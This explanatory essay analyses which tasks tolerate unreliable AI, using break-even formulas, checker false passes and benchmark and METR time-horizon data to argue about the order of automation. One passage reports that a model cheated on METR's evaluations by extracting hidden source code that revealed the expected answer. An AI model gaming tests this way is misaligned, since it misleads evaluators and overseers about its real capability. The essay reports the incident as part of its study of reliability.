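# Which tasks tolerate unreliable AI, and what that says about the order of automation

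## What does it mean for a task to tolerate unreliable AI?

A task's *error tolerance* is how low an AI's success rate can be while the AI is still worth using for that task. Some tasks are worth giving to an AI that fails nine times in ten, while for others even one failure in ten thousand is too many. Error tolerance matters for forecasting because AI systems can usually do a task some of the time well before they can do it reliably. Until they are reliable, the error-tolerant tasks are the ones worth handing over.

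Factoring a large number tolerates unreliable AI about as well as any task can. On September 19, 2026, Stephen Weis, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to split a 270-digit number called RSA-896 into its two prime factors. The firm RSA Security had published the number as part of a factoring challenge, and a common form of encryption relies on the difficulty of factoring longer numbers of the same kind. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives both factors, so anyone can multiply them and see whether the result is RSA-896. When another engineer factored a slightly smaller number earlier that month, Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* pointed out that one division on a calculator would confirm the result. Claude's work on RSA-896 ran on idle graphics processors, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16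 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026), so a dead end wasted little and harmed nobody.

A wrong drug dose can reach a patient before anyone catches it, because no check is as quick as the multiplication that exposes a wrong factor. *User Beware* (Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues, 2026) tested six free chatbots, including Claude, in mid-2025 by asking for antibiotic doses for three invented patients with failing kidneys. Agreement with doses that the team had drawn from the literature averaged 63%. When an investigator asked the same chatbot the same question three times, the daily dose varied by up to 1000%. For a two-year-old weighing 10 kilograms, Claude once worked through several correct equations and then recommended 320 to 400 milligrams a day, where the literature supports 800 to 1,200. The sign of too low a dose is an infection that doesn't clear, which may take days to notice in a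 child who is very ill for other reasons too. Nearly all the answers (98%) recommended measuring the drug in the patient's blood, but that check comes after the patient has had the drug. This would still be true with newer models, though they would probably give better doses.

### Capability and reliability

From here on, capability means what an AI system can do on at least some attempts. Reliability means how consistently it does so across repeated attempts and changed conditions, and how well it avoids severe failures.

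Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured the distance between the two with 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and the scoring considers four attempts at each, 16 in all. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, and in every group they could get at least one of the 16 attempts right. Yet they got all 16 right in only 85.8% of groups on average. (The team kept only questions that some model had already failed, so ordinary easy questions would show a smaller gap.)

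*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) adds predictability, meaning whether a system can recognise when it is likely to fail. Its scheme comes from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. An AI that always fails on the same known tenth of cases is much easier to use than one that fails on a random tenth, because people know which cases to check. The paper also stresses that reliability does not follow from capability. A highly capable system can be erratic, while a modest one can be very dependable within a narrow range.

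### Three properties that make failure affordable

*Checking cost* is the time, money and skill it takes to tell a right output from a wrong one. The checker may be a person, a test, a program or an instrument, and it is automatic if it needs no person. Checkers also make mistakes, and a wrong output that the checker accepts is called a false pass.

Factoring is one of several cases in John D. Cook's *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) where checking an answer takes far less work than finding it. A student who guesses the solution to a differential equation can check it by substituting it into the equation. Some optimisation methods produce a certificate that lets a phone confirm an answer that took a powerful computer to find. But this advantage can vanish when the answer is that no solution exists, because that is usually much harder to prove than existence, which takes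 only one example.

Most office work comes with no proof that it is correct. Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering at Georgia Tech, is quoted in *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors* (Wilkins, 2026) as saying that reviewing a draft is tiring because the reviewer doesn't know whether there is an error, where it might be or what form it might take, and so has no obvious point at which to stop. The effort of checking differs so much from task to task that Wilkins's conclusion, that checking wipes out the gains from AI at work, is too sweeping. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, quoted by Willison (2025), gives a more useful rule, which is that error-prone AI helps if checking the output is faster than doing the work. Finding a product that meets a list of specifications, for example, easily passes this test.

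*Recoverability* is how fully and easily people can undo the harm of an error once they notice it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) contrasts reversible actions, such as drafting an email or flagging a database entry, with irreversible ones, such as sending the email or deleting the database. Recovery also depends on noticing the error in time. *Trusting AI*, on Seth's Blog, gives the example of an AI that invests a person's entire retirement savings without oversight. Each trade might be reversible on the day, but by the time the owner learns that the strategy was bad, the money is gone.

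*Value of a success* is what one correct output is worth compared with the harm done by failures. Scott Alexander's *Rule Thinkers In, Not Out* (2019) imagines a box that produces a scientific hypothesis at the press of a button. Half the hypotheses are false and half are as important as relativity. The box would still be the most valuable object in the world, because finding an idea as important as relativity would take only two tests on average. Someone would still have to run those tests, but the value of the successes would justify the work.

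A task can have any one of these properties and lack the other two. When an AI-guided saw cuts shelves to length, a tape measure is enough to check each cut in seconds, but a board cut too short can't be lengthened, and a good cut is worth no more than the price of a shelf. When an AI sorts twenty years of old email into folders, moving a misfiled message takes one click, but finding it means reading through the archive, and no single correct filing is worth much. In oil exploration, one strike can pay for many dry wells, but only drilling shows whether the AI picked a good spot, and the money spent on a dry well can't be recovered.

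### The setting decides

The three properties depend on the task and its setting, not on the AI. The same code from the same model, with the same chance of a bug, is tolerable in a prototype that a programmer will run briefly and throw away, but not in a pacemaker. Regulators already think this way. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation authority's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, which is based on the consequences of an aircraft failing, whatever software is on board.

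How much error a medical task tolerates can depend on the patient. In *Large Language Model–Based Clinical Decision Support for Antibiotic Selection and Dose Recommendation* (2026), physicians reviewed 45 errors by an AI system that recommends antibiotics for hospital patients with pneumonia. They judged 43 safe but suboptimal and two potentially unsafe, both because the system gave too little weight to the patient's liver or kidney function. The sample is small, but it suggests that antibiotic choice tolerates a fair amount of error in most patients and very little in those with impaired liver or kidney function.

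A task's tolerance for error can also be estimated from current practice. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) bases the accuracy a task requires on how often the employees who now do it make mistakes. This is a sensible baseline, though customers and courts may well hold a machine to a stricter standard.

The setting includes who is harmed by errors. The *deployer* is the person or organisation that decides to use the AI, and an *externalised error* is one that harms someone other than the deployer. A landlord who screens tenants with an unreliable program loses almost nothing when it rejects a good applicant, so the task tolerates errors from the landlord's point of view but not from the applicant's. Since the deployer decides whether to use the AI, the deployer's tolerance should predict use.

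### Assistance and automation

*Assistance* differs from *automation* in that a person reviews each output before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues consider an agent (an AI system that carries out multi-step work with software tools) that gets nine tasks in ten right, when nobody can tell in advance which one it will get wrong. They argue that such an agent can be worth having as an assistant, even though its failures would rule out letting it work alone. They attribute the wide adoption of AI coding assistants, despite their imperfect reliability, to human review.

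Assistance tolerates lower reliability because review lets people catch errors before they do much harm, such as a wrong figure in an email that hasn't been sent. But someone has to check every output, including the correct ones, so assistance suits unreliable AI only while checking takes less effort than doing the work by hand.

Tolerating unreliable AI also requires the reviewer to actually check its work. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a formal model of a worker who chooses whether to use AI and how hard to check it, separates the AI's true success rate from the rate the worker believes in. A worker who overestimates that rate has reason to check too little. In the model, limited time and attention also push workers towards delegating or checking less. *Trusting AI* describes how, in everyday use, people see the AI get things right, verify less often, and start using it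 for tasks where a mistake would matter more. By then the arrangement is closer to automation, even if it is still called assistance.

Published statistics separate automation from assistance differently than the definitions here do. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) describes Anthropic's data on how people use Claude, which sort conversations into types such as "learning" and "directive". Researchers count some types as augmenting a worker and others as automating the task. Telling Claude to write a whole report counts as automation even if the user then reads every line, whereas under the definitions here Claude is assisting that user.

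### A starting classification

The table rates ten familiar tasks on the three properties from the deployer's point of view. These ratings are starting judgments based on reasoning about each task, before looking at where AI has taken over, and they need to be tested against evidence from each field.

| Task in its setting | Checking cost | Recoverability | Value of a success against its failures | Tolerance (starting judgment) |
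|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factoring a large number | Almost none | Full | High | Very high |
| Proving an open theorem, with a program that checks proofs | Low | Full | High | Very high |
| Fixing a bug in a prototype that has good tests | Low | High | Moderate | High |
| Sending fraudulent emails (for the fraudster) | Low: a victim pays or does not | High | High | High |
| Drafting an email that the sender will read | Low | Full until sent | Low | High |
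| Proposing a new drug molecule | Very high: laboratory work, then trials | High until people take it | Very high | Middling |
| Answering customers' questions unattended | Fairly high: many errors draw no complaint | Mostly high | Low | Middling |
| Writing code for a pacemaker | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Dosing a patient with failing kidneys | High, and often late | Low | Low | Low |
| Driving a car in city traffic | Errors show at once, but too late | Low | Low: one trip | Very low |

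### The hypothesis and its rivals

The hypothesis is that AI takes over tasks with more of these properties first, and that its dangers arrive in the same order. For dangers, what matters is how much unreliability the attacker can tolerate. A fraudster can send a million messages, lose nothing on the failures and profit from a handful of replies, whereas someone planning a single attack that must work the first time needs reliable help.

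Parts of this idea have been published before. A 2017 list of criteria for work suited to machine learning included tolerance for error. Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, called verifiability the "most predictive feature" of the new kind of automation (quoted in Willison, 2025). His reason differs from the economic one, however. An AI can practise a task during training if the results are easy to check repeatedly, so it gets better at that task. If so, easy checking raises the AI's reliability as well as lowering the reliability that the task needs, and the two effects are hard to tell apart from the outside. *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, as MIT Sloan summarises it, argues that AI makes work cheap to produce but not to judge, so the capacity to check limits how much of the benefit the economy can collect.

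The hypothesis would be in doubt if AI took over many low-tolerance tasks early, and driving already looks like a possible counterexample. It would also be in doubt if tolerance were only correlated with whatever actually determines the order of automation, though this would be harder to notice. Several other factors could determine that order.

AI may simply be best where it has the most data to learn from, and programmers have put a vast amount of code online. *Position* (2026), a paper on forecasting AI's effect on jobs, lists data availability, IT systems and management among the reasons the same AI benefits some firms much more than others. Legal argument could help separate the effect of data from the effect of easy checking, because libraries are full of it but no quick test shows whether a new brief is sound.

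Some tasks may also be automated early because they are wholly digital. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) warns that a task that seems suitable for AI may depend on physical access or real-time interaction. Warehouse picking is a good test case because wrong items are easy to spot and put back, but the work is physical. If it is automated much later than desk work that tolerates errors equally well, being digital matters in its own right.

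The effect of licensing is harder to separate from that of error tolerance. Laws reserve much of medicine and law for qualified people, which would slow automation there whatever the error rates. But legislators tend to license work because its mistakes are hard to undo, so licensing is partly a result of low tolerance. Licensed tasks with mild errors show the effect of licensing more clearly. In prescribing glasses, for example, a mistake usually means a headache and a new pair of lenses.

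Finally, the same labor saving is worth more when wages are higher. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) examines how the use of AI agents varies with an occupation's pay and education, and *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) plots AI use against median wages. If pay were the main driver of automation, AI should be affecting surgeons and airline pilots more than data-entry clerks, but tolerance for unreliable AI predicts the reverse.

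Speed and breadth may matter too. *Where AI Provides Value*, an essay on security expert Bruce Schneier's site, gives the example of online advertising, where AI models decide thousands of times a second how much to bid for a display slot. No person could keep up, however careful. But a bad bid loses only a fraction of a cent, so the tolerance hypothesis explains this example just as well.

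## How reliable must AI be for a task, and how reliable is it now?

Four amounts of money determine how much error a task tolerates: the value V of a correct output, the loss L when someone uses a wrong one, the cost c of an attempt and the cost v of a check. Let p be the AI's chance of getting an attempt right.

### The break-even success rate

Suppose a restaurant uses an AI to translate notices for foreign guests. A correct translation is worth $100 to the restaurant, and each attempt costs $1. If nobody checks the result, the restaurant gains V with probability p, loses L with probability 1 − p, and pays c either way. Its average gain is pV − (1 − p)L − c, which is positive when

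p > (L + c) / (V + L).

If the notice gives the opening hours and a mistake costs $10 in annoyed guests, the AI pays for itself once it is right more than 10% of the time. For an allergy warning, where a mistake costs $10,000, it has to be right more than 99% of the time. When the cost of a mistake (L) is much larger than the value of a success (V), the task tolerates a failure rate of roughly V divided by L. For example, if a mistake costs a hundred times what a success is worth, the AI can fail about once in a hundred tries.

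Now suppose a bilingual waiter reads each translation, never misjudges one, and sends the wrong ones back for another try. Wrong translations no longer reach the guests, so L drops out of the sum. The AI needs 1/p attempts on average, and each costs c + v, so it pays for itself when

p > (c + v) / V.

If a check costs $1, the AI needs to succeed only 2% of the time, for both the allergy warning and the opening hours. If the restaurant has to pay a professional $60 to check, the AI needs to succeed 61% of the time.

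Checking a single attempt saves L with probability 1 − p, so it is worth paying for only while (1 − p)L is greater than v. The $60 check on the allergy warning is worth paying for until the AI is right 99.4% of the time. The same check on the opening hours is never worth paying for, because it could save at most $10. Better AI can therefore move a task from assistance to automation, even if the task itself doesn't change, because review comes to cost more than the errors it would prevent.

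### Checkers that make mistakes

Suppose a waiter checks an AI's translations and approves every correct one, but also 5% of the wrong ones. If the AI is right 90% of the time, about 0.6% of the approved translations are wrong. If it is right 10% of the time, the waiter approves 10 correct translations and 4.5 wrong ones in every hundred attempts, so 31% of the approved translations are wrong. If it is right once in a thousand attempts, 98% are wrong. A search that relies on rare successes therefore needs a checker that rejects almost every wrong output, even if failed attempts do little harm.

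With false passes, the break-even rate becomes

p > (fL + c + v) / (V + fL).

If the checker lets through one wrong translation in twenty, the required reliability rises from 2% to 2.5% for the opening hours, and from 2% to 84% for the allergy warning. A checker that lets through only one in a thousand lowers the requirement for the allergy warning to 11%. So when errors are serious, a better checker can help more than a better AI. The false-pass rate can also rise over time, for instance if the AI produces more than the reviewer can read carefully.

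### The person who could do the work instead

The calculations so far compare using the AI with leaving the task undone. Usually a person could do the task, so the AI has to be a better option than that person. If a translator would write the notice correctly for a fee h of $40, using the AI with perfect checking saves money only when its success rate p is above (c + v)/h. That threshold is 5% with a $1 check. With a $60 check, no success rate is high enough because checking costs more than hiring the translator, so Arvind Narayanan's rule applies again.

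If nobody checks the AI's output, the AI has to be right with probability above 1 − (h − c)/(V + L). Skipping the check raises the requirement for the opening hours from 10% to 65%. For the allergy warning, the requirement is 99.6%. Translators also make mistakes, and each percentage point of human error lowers the requirement by one point. If the translator gets one notice in 500 wrong, the requirement for the allergy warning falls to 99.4%.

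| Arrangement | AI pays when p is above | Error costs $10 | Error costs $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | (L + c) / (V + L) | 10% | 99.0% |
| Perfect $1 check, with retries | (c + v) / V | 2% | 2% |
| Perfect $60 check, with retries | (c + v) / V | 61% | 61% |
| $1 check with 5% false passes | (fL + c + v) / (V + fL) | 2.5% | 84% |
| No check, a person would do it for $40 | 1 − (h − c) / (V + L) | 65% | 99.6% |
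| Perfect $1 check, a person would do it for $40 | (c + v) / h | 5% | 5% |

### Failures that repeat

The retry formula is accurate only if attempts are independent, and real failures are less random than that. With independent attempts, an AI with a 50% chance of success would almost certainly succeed within ten tries. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a regularly updated page from a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reports results for an agent running OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-5 on software tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

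Suppose that attempts on the mixed tasks succeed half the time. A first attempt at a randomly chosen task has a 50% chance of success. If it fails, the task is more likely to be one that the agent can't do at all, so a second attempt has only a 17% chance. The chance falls to 10% on the third attempt and 6% on the fourth. If a check costs $10, the break-even chance of success is 11%, so the user should give up after two failures. Even unlimited retries would complete only two-thirds of the tasks.

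An imperfect checker is also much more dangerous when the AI keeps failing on the same tasks. If the user retries until a checker with a 5% false-pass rate accepts an answer, it will eventually accept a wrong one for every task the AI can't do. In this example, about 35% of accepted answers would be wrong, compared with 5% if each attempt at every task had an independent 50% chance of success. Stopping after two attempts cuts the 35% to 7%.

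Switching to another company's model is of limited help, because different models often fail on the same question. In one group of four closely related spatial puzzles that Kelly and colleagues describe, 15 of the 18 models they tested got the same puzzle wrong at least once. That puzzle accounted for 78 of the group's 89 failures. This overlap is also a reason to be cautious about using one AI to check another.

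### One success in ten tries, or ten in a row

When results are easy to check and failures do little harm, an AI needs to succeed only once in many attempts. An AI working unattended needs to succeed many times in a row. With a 90% chance of success on each independent attempt, an AI is nearly certain to succeed at least once in ten tries but has only a 35% chance of succeeding all ten times. Raising that 35% to 99% requires a 99.9% success rate on each attempt. An AI with a 10% success rate has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten tries, which may be enough for someone looking for a software bug, but essentially no chance of ten successes in a row.

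When an error at any step ruins the result, an agent has to get every step right. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 50 steps without an error about 60% of the time. If each step is checked, the agent can redo a faulty one before building on it. Two jobs of the same length can therefore need very different reliability, depending on whether errors show up along the way or only at the end.

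### Measured reliability

Rabanser and colleagues tested agents built on 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline, and the team used the 26 tasks whose answer keys an earlier audit had found sound. Each agent tried each task five times. The team also reworded the instructions, made tools fail on purpose, changed the format of the data and asked the agents how confident they were. It used the results to calculate twelve measures of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

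Accuracy rose much faster than reliability. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the least accurate agent completes 16.7% of tasks and scores 0.69 out of 1 for overall reliability. The most accurate completes 80.0% and scores 0.85. Reliability improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and barely on the GAIA benchmark.

Part of this lag comes from how the team measures consistency. An agent that succeeds on a fraction p of its attempts at a task scores (2p − 1)², which is 1 if it always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The least accurate agent therefore gets 0.80 for outcome consistency, largely because it fails repeatedly. An agent that completes about half of all tasks gets 0.55, the lowest score in the table, and the most accurate agent gets 0.85. An agent that improves from completing almost no tasks to completing about half will usually score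 lower on consistency, though any deployer would prefer the improved version. The measure suits the team's purpose of separating reliability from accuracy, but it is little help in judging whether an agent has reached a task's break-even point.

The test by Kelly and colleagues is closer to what a deployer needs because only correct answers count, but it covers single questions rather than long jobs. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, getting all 16 attempts right in 92.4% of question groups. Small differences between models on a single try became large over 16 tries. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind when all 16 had to be right.

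People trying each original question once, without tools, got 90.8% right, which is lower than the best models' single-try scores, even though the team had already dropped questions that too many people missed. The team didn't ask people to repeat questions or try the variants, so there are no human results to compare with the models' 16-attempt scores. People found questions about pictures easiest and found logic and arithmetic harder, while models showed roughly the reverse. A reviewer who skips questions that look easy will therefore miss some of the outputs that most need checking.

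Across the 18 models in this test, 95% of failures were wrong answers. Only 5% were refusals, answers cut off by a length limit or technical errors, which are easier to notice. In about 40% of the cases the team analysed, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. Near misses like these are probably harder to catch than nonsense, so checkers have to spend more time or let more errors through.

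### How success falls with task length

METR's measurements cover longer work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the *50% time horizon*, the length of task that an AI completes half the time. Task length is how long a skilled person takes, not how long the AI runs. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that METR has agents attempt more than a hundred software tasks several times each, then fits a curve relating the chance of success to the logarithm of task length. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 80%. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%.

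The simplest model of this decline assumes a fixed chance of a fatal mistake per minute of work. GPT-5's success rate would then halve with each extra 2 hours 17 minutes of task length, and it would be 80% on tasks of 44 minutes. Its measured 80% horizon was shorter, so it failed more often on short tasks than the model predicts. On very long tasks, the fitted curve gives higher success rates than the model does. At ten times the 50% horizon, the curve gives about 13% and the model gives 0.1%. These differences could both arise if tasks vary in ways other than length, so that some short ones are too hard for the AI and some long ones are easy for it.

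Deployers with low-tolerance tasks need to know time horizons at 99% reliability or higher, which METR doesn't report. Measuring them would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken ones would distort the result. Extending GPT-5's curve puts its 99% horizon at about half a minute. The same calculation with METR's February 2026 estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 (about 14.5 hours at 50% and one hour at 80%) gives nine seconds. The newer model is very unlikely to have been worse at tiny tasks, so the difference mostly shows that the curve isn't informative this far from the data.

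Even the 50% figures are now less certain. METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake in March, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally, because the test has few very long tasks. When METR (2026) expanded the set in January, it had measured human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more. METR now warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable.

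*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that systematic error in the human task times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but their doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that the 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude.

A model can pass a test by cheating. In June, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a higher rate than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Its time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored the runs in which it cheated.

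Real work is harder than METR's tasks, which have clear goals and automatic scoring. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers agents that work inside the company. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that these agents complete 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models.

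Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such company data with extrapolations of METR's horizons. For the best models at the start of September, the extrapolation gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times the estimate of about 12 minutes from OpenAI's internal work. The comparison probably overstates the gap because, as Naam acknowledges, some real tasks may be impossible. If more than a fifth of the tasks at some length are impossible, no agent can reach 80% there. Still, the gap is so large that a deployer would be unwise to read METR's figures as success rates for ordinary office work.

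### The distance to aviation

Aircraft regulators' target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours is an extreme case of the arithmetic above. In the unchecked formula, a task tolerates only one failure in a billion if a failure does about a billion times as much harm as a success does good. GPT-6.2 Astra got about 2% of single attempts wrong in the test by Kelly and colleagues. That rate is per question rather than per hour, the questions were chosen to trip up models, and none of the errors was catastrophic. But no plausible adjustment for these differences would close a gap of about seven orders of magnitude.

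Testing alone couldn't show that an AI had met such a target. To be 95% confident that something fails less than once in N trials, a tester needs about 3N trials without a failure. That is 300 trials for a success rate of 99%, but three billion hours for the aviation target, or about 340,000 years of continuous flying. (Developers of driverless cars face the same problem, with miles in place of hours.)

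Engineers get around this partly by combining independent parts. If three systems each fail once in a thousand hours and their failures are unrelated, all three fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Three AI models from different companies wouldn't give the same protection because their failures are related, as the spatial puzzle that 15 models got wrong shows.

### Is reliability catching up?

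The newest models give some reason to think so. In the test by Kelly and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 3.2% of single attempts wrong and GPT-6.2 Astra got 2.2% wrong, about a third fewer. The share of question groups with at least one error among 16 attempts fell by more than half, from 16.6% to 7.6%, so reliability improved faster than accuracy for this pair of models. Anthropic's Claude Fable got 49.7% of groups fully right in version 5.1 and 73.7% in version 5.2.

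GPT-6.2 Astra's remaining errors are mostly on questions that it gets wrong every time. If its errors were independent, it would have got 16 out of 16 right in only about 70% of groups. Repeated failures on the same questions raise that share, since they leave more of the other questions free of errors, but they also mean that retrying achieves almost nothing. Astra found at least one right answer for 97.9% of questions when given four attempts at each, compared with 97.8% on a single try.

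Deployers can also gain some reliability by using more computing power. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 used its maximum reasoning effort instead of its lowest, the share of groups it got fully right rose from 35.3% to 67.6%. In the break-even formulas, this raises both c and p, which is worthwhile whenever errors are expensive. Extra reasoning helps much more with text than with pictures. It raised Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones.

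METR's data suggest that reliability follows capability after a delay. METR finds very similar trends in time horizons at 50% and 80% success, and expects the same at higher levels. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for the original plot. At that pace, a task that an AI completes half the time would reach 80% about ten months later with GPT-5's ratio between the two horizons, or about fifteen months later with Opus 4.6's. Reaching 99% would take nearly three years, if GPT-5's extrapolated 99% horizon of half a minute is anywhere near right. These rough figures suggest that otherwise similar tasks could be automated years apart if their tolerances for error are very different.

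The fall in AI's success rate on longer tasks can also be read more optimistically, because people fail more often on longer tasks too. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* concludes that by Claude 4.5, AI's success rate fell with task length about as gradually as that of METR's human testers. If that holds, length alone no longer puts AI at a disadvantage to people, and "how long a task can it do?" becomes the wrong question. The author concedes that the trend is noisy and prefers to extrapolate the horizons directly.

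METR's latest update makes a simple extrapolation of AI progress harder to trust. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November. Newsroom America reports continued exponential improvement in some capabilities, but METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

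Rabanser and colleagues found that newer models break rules less often and are better *calibrated*, meaning that their stated confidence is closer to their actual success rate. Tool failures and changed data formats now do little harm to most agents, but rewording a request still matters. The agent with the highest reliability score keeps only 84% of its successes when requests are reworded. Consistency has improved little, and smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a more capable model has more ways to approach a task. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. These models are older than the ones that did best in the test by Kelly and colleagues, so both findings could be right.

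The most serious weakness for deployers is probably that agents are poor at *discrimination*, which means telling their successes from their failures. An agent that reports 80% confidence on every task and succeeds on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help deployers choose which outputs to check. On the Princeton tracker, where a coin flip would score 0.5 for discrimination, the most accurate agent scores 0.54 and the least accurate 0.57. Agents have generally improved at this on the customer-service tasks, but not on GAIA, where some of the newest are worse than older ones.

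If the restaurant's AI got one notice in ten wrong and reliably flagged it, the professional would read only that one, and the average cost of checking would fall from $60 to $6 a notice. When the AI's score is near 0.5, the professional has to read all ten.

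## Does easy checking also make AI better at a task?

Easy checking lowers the success rate an AI needs, because people can discard its failures. It can also raise the success rate the AI achieves, if the company building the AI uses the checks during training. This second effect was Andrej Karpathy's reason for treating verifiability as the best predictor of automation.

### Learning from a checker

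Developers first train a language model to predict text. They then improve it with *reinforcement learning*, in which the model makes many attempts at a task and the developers adjust it to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

Suppose a developer has thousands of maths problems and a key with the answers. The model attempts the first problem 16 times, and its attempts differ because it picks each word partly at random. A short program scores each attempt 1 if its final answer matches the key and 0 if it doesn't. If four attempts are right, the average score is 0.25, so each right attempt is 0.75 above average and each wrong one is 0.25 below. The training software then changes the model's internal numbers, its *weights*, to make the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these differences. After many rounds on many problems, the approaches that led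 to right answers become more common, without anyone having to show the model how to solve a problem.

In this simple version, the total push towards right answers is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the model's success rate on the problem, so it is strongest when the model succeeds half the time. If the model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, about 98% of batches of 16 contain no success. Every attempt in those batches gets the same score, so the model learns nothing from them. The same happens if it fails once in a thousand attempts. Training with a checker is therefore good at turning something a model does occasionally into something it usually does, but slow to make success nearly certain. This may be partly why reliability lags behind capability.

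### Verifier's law

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei generalizes this mechanism into a rule that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He goes further and predicts that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. He also lists five conditions that make a task easy to verify for the purposes of training.

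| Condition | Meaning | A task that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed truth | People agree on which answers are good | Choosing a colour for a living room |
| Fast | A check takes seconds | Finding out whether a new diet improves health |
| Scalable | Many checks can run at once | Improving a soup with one expert taster |
| Low noise | The score closely tracks real quality | Fixing software whose tests miss most bugs |
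| Graded reward | The score separates better attempts from worse ones | Guessing the combination of a safe |

The speed and price of checks matter much more in training than in use, because training can require so many of them. The restaurant in the earlier example could afford a $60 check on an allergy warning, but if training takes a million scored attempts, checks at that price would cost $60 million. A check that takes a day is tolerable for a single report, but a thousand rounds of training that each wait a day for scores would take almost three years.

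Wei points out that people can also make a task easier to check by doing some work in advance. Checking code by reading it is tedious, but once somebody has written a good set of tests, checking any number of programs takes almost no effort. An answer key does the same for a maths competition.

Wei's main evidence is that most published AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has now solved most of them. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because, as he acknowledges, researchers rarely build benchmarks that are hard to score, which leaves few hard-to-check tasks for comparison. The bolder prediction is also hard to disprove because it covers only tasks that are "possible to solve", so a supporter can always say that a checkable task AI hasn't solved may be impossible.

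### Guessing and checking on one problem

Wei's best example is AlphaEvolve, a system that Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025. The user gives it a problem description, a simple starting program and an *evaluator*, which is code that runs a candidate program and returns a score. A language model rewrites some of the best programs so far, the evaluator scores the new versions, and the best of them are used in the next round. Because the collection of programs improves while the language model's weights stay the same, AlphaEvolve gets some of the benefit of training while working on a single problem.

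One such problem is to find the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of side 1. It meets all five of Wei's conditions, since a computer can instantly confirm that the small hexagons fit, and a smaller outer hexagon is always better. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that in launch tests on more than 50 open problems, the system matched the best known solution about 75% of the time and beat it 20% of the time. Its uses have since spread beyond mathematics. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that in power-grid planning, the system raised the share of cases in which another AI model found a workable solution from 14% to over 88%.

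In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and described what made it work. They usually had it write programs that search for an answer, and gave each program a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best answer so far. One slow call to the language model could then start a search through millions of candidates that used little compute.

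They also compared an expensive language model with one that cost 15 to 30 times less. On a fairly easy problem, the cheap model needed about twice as many calls but still cost less overall, and it beat the best published result for a few dollars. With a good checker, a less reliable model can therefore be more economical. But on a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate solutions, and more retries couldn't make up for that.

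The team's experience with scoring supports Wei's fifth condition. One problem asks for an arrangement of cylinders in which every pair touches. Counting the cylinders that touch gives a near miss the same score as a hopeless arrangement. AlphaEvolve found solutions faster when the team scored arrangements by the distances between cylinders, because the score improved as the arrangements got closer to a solution.

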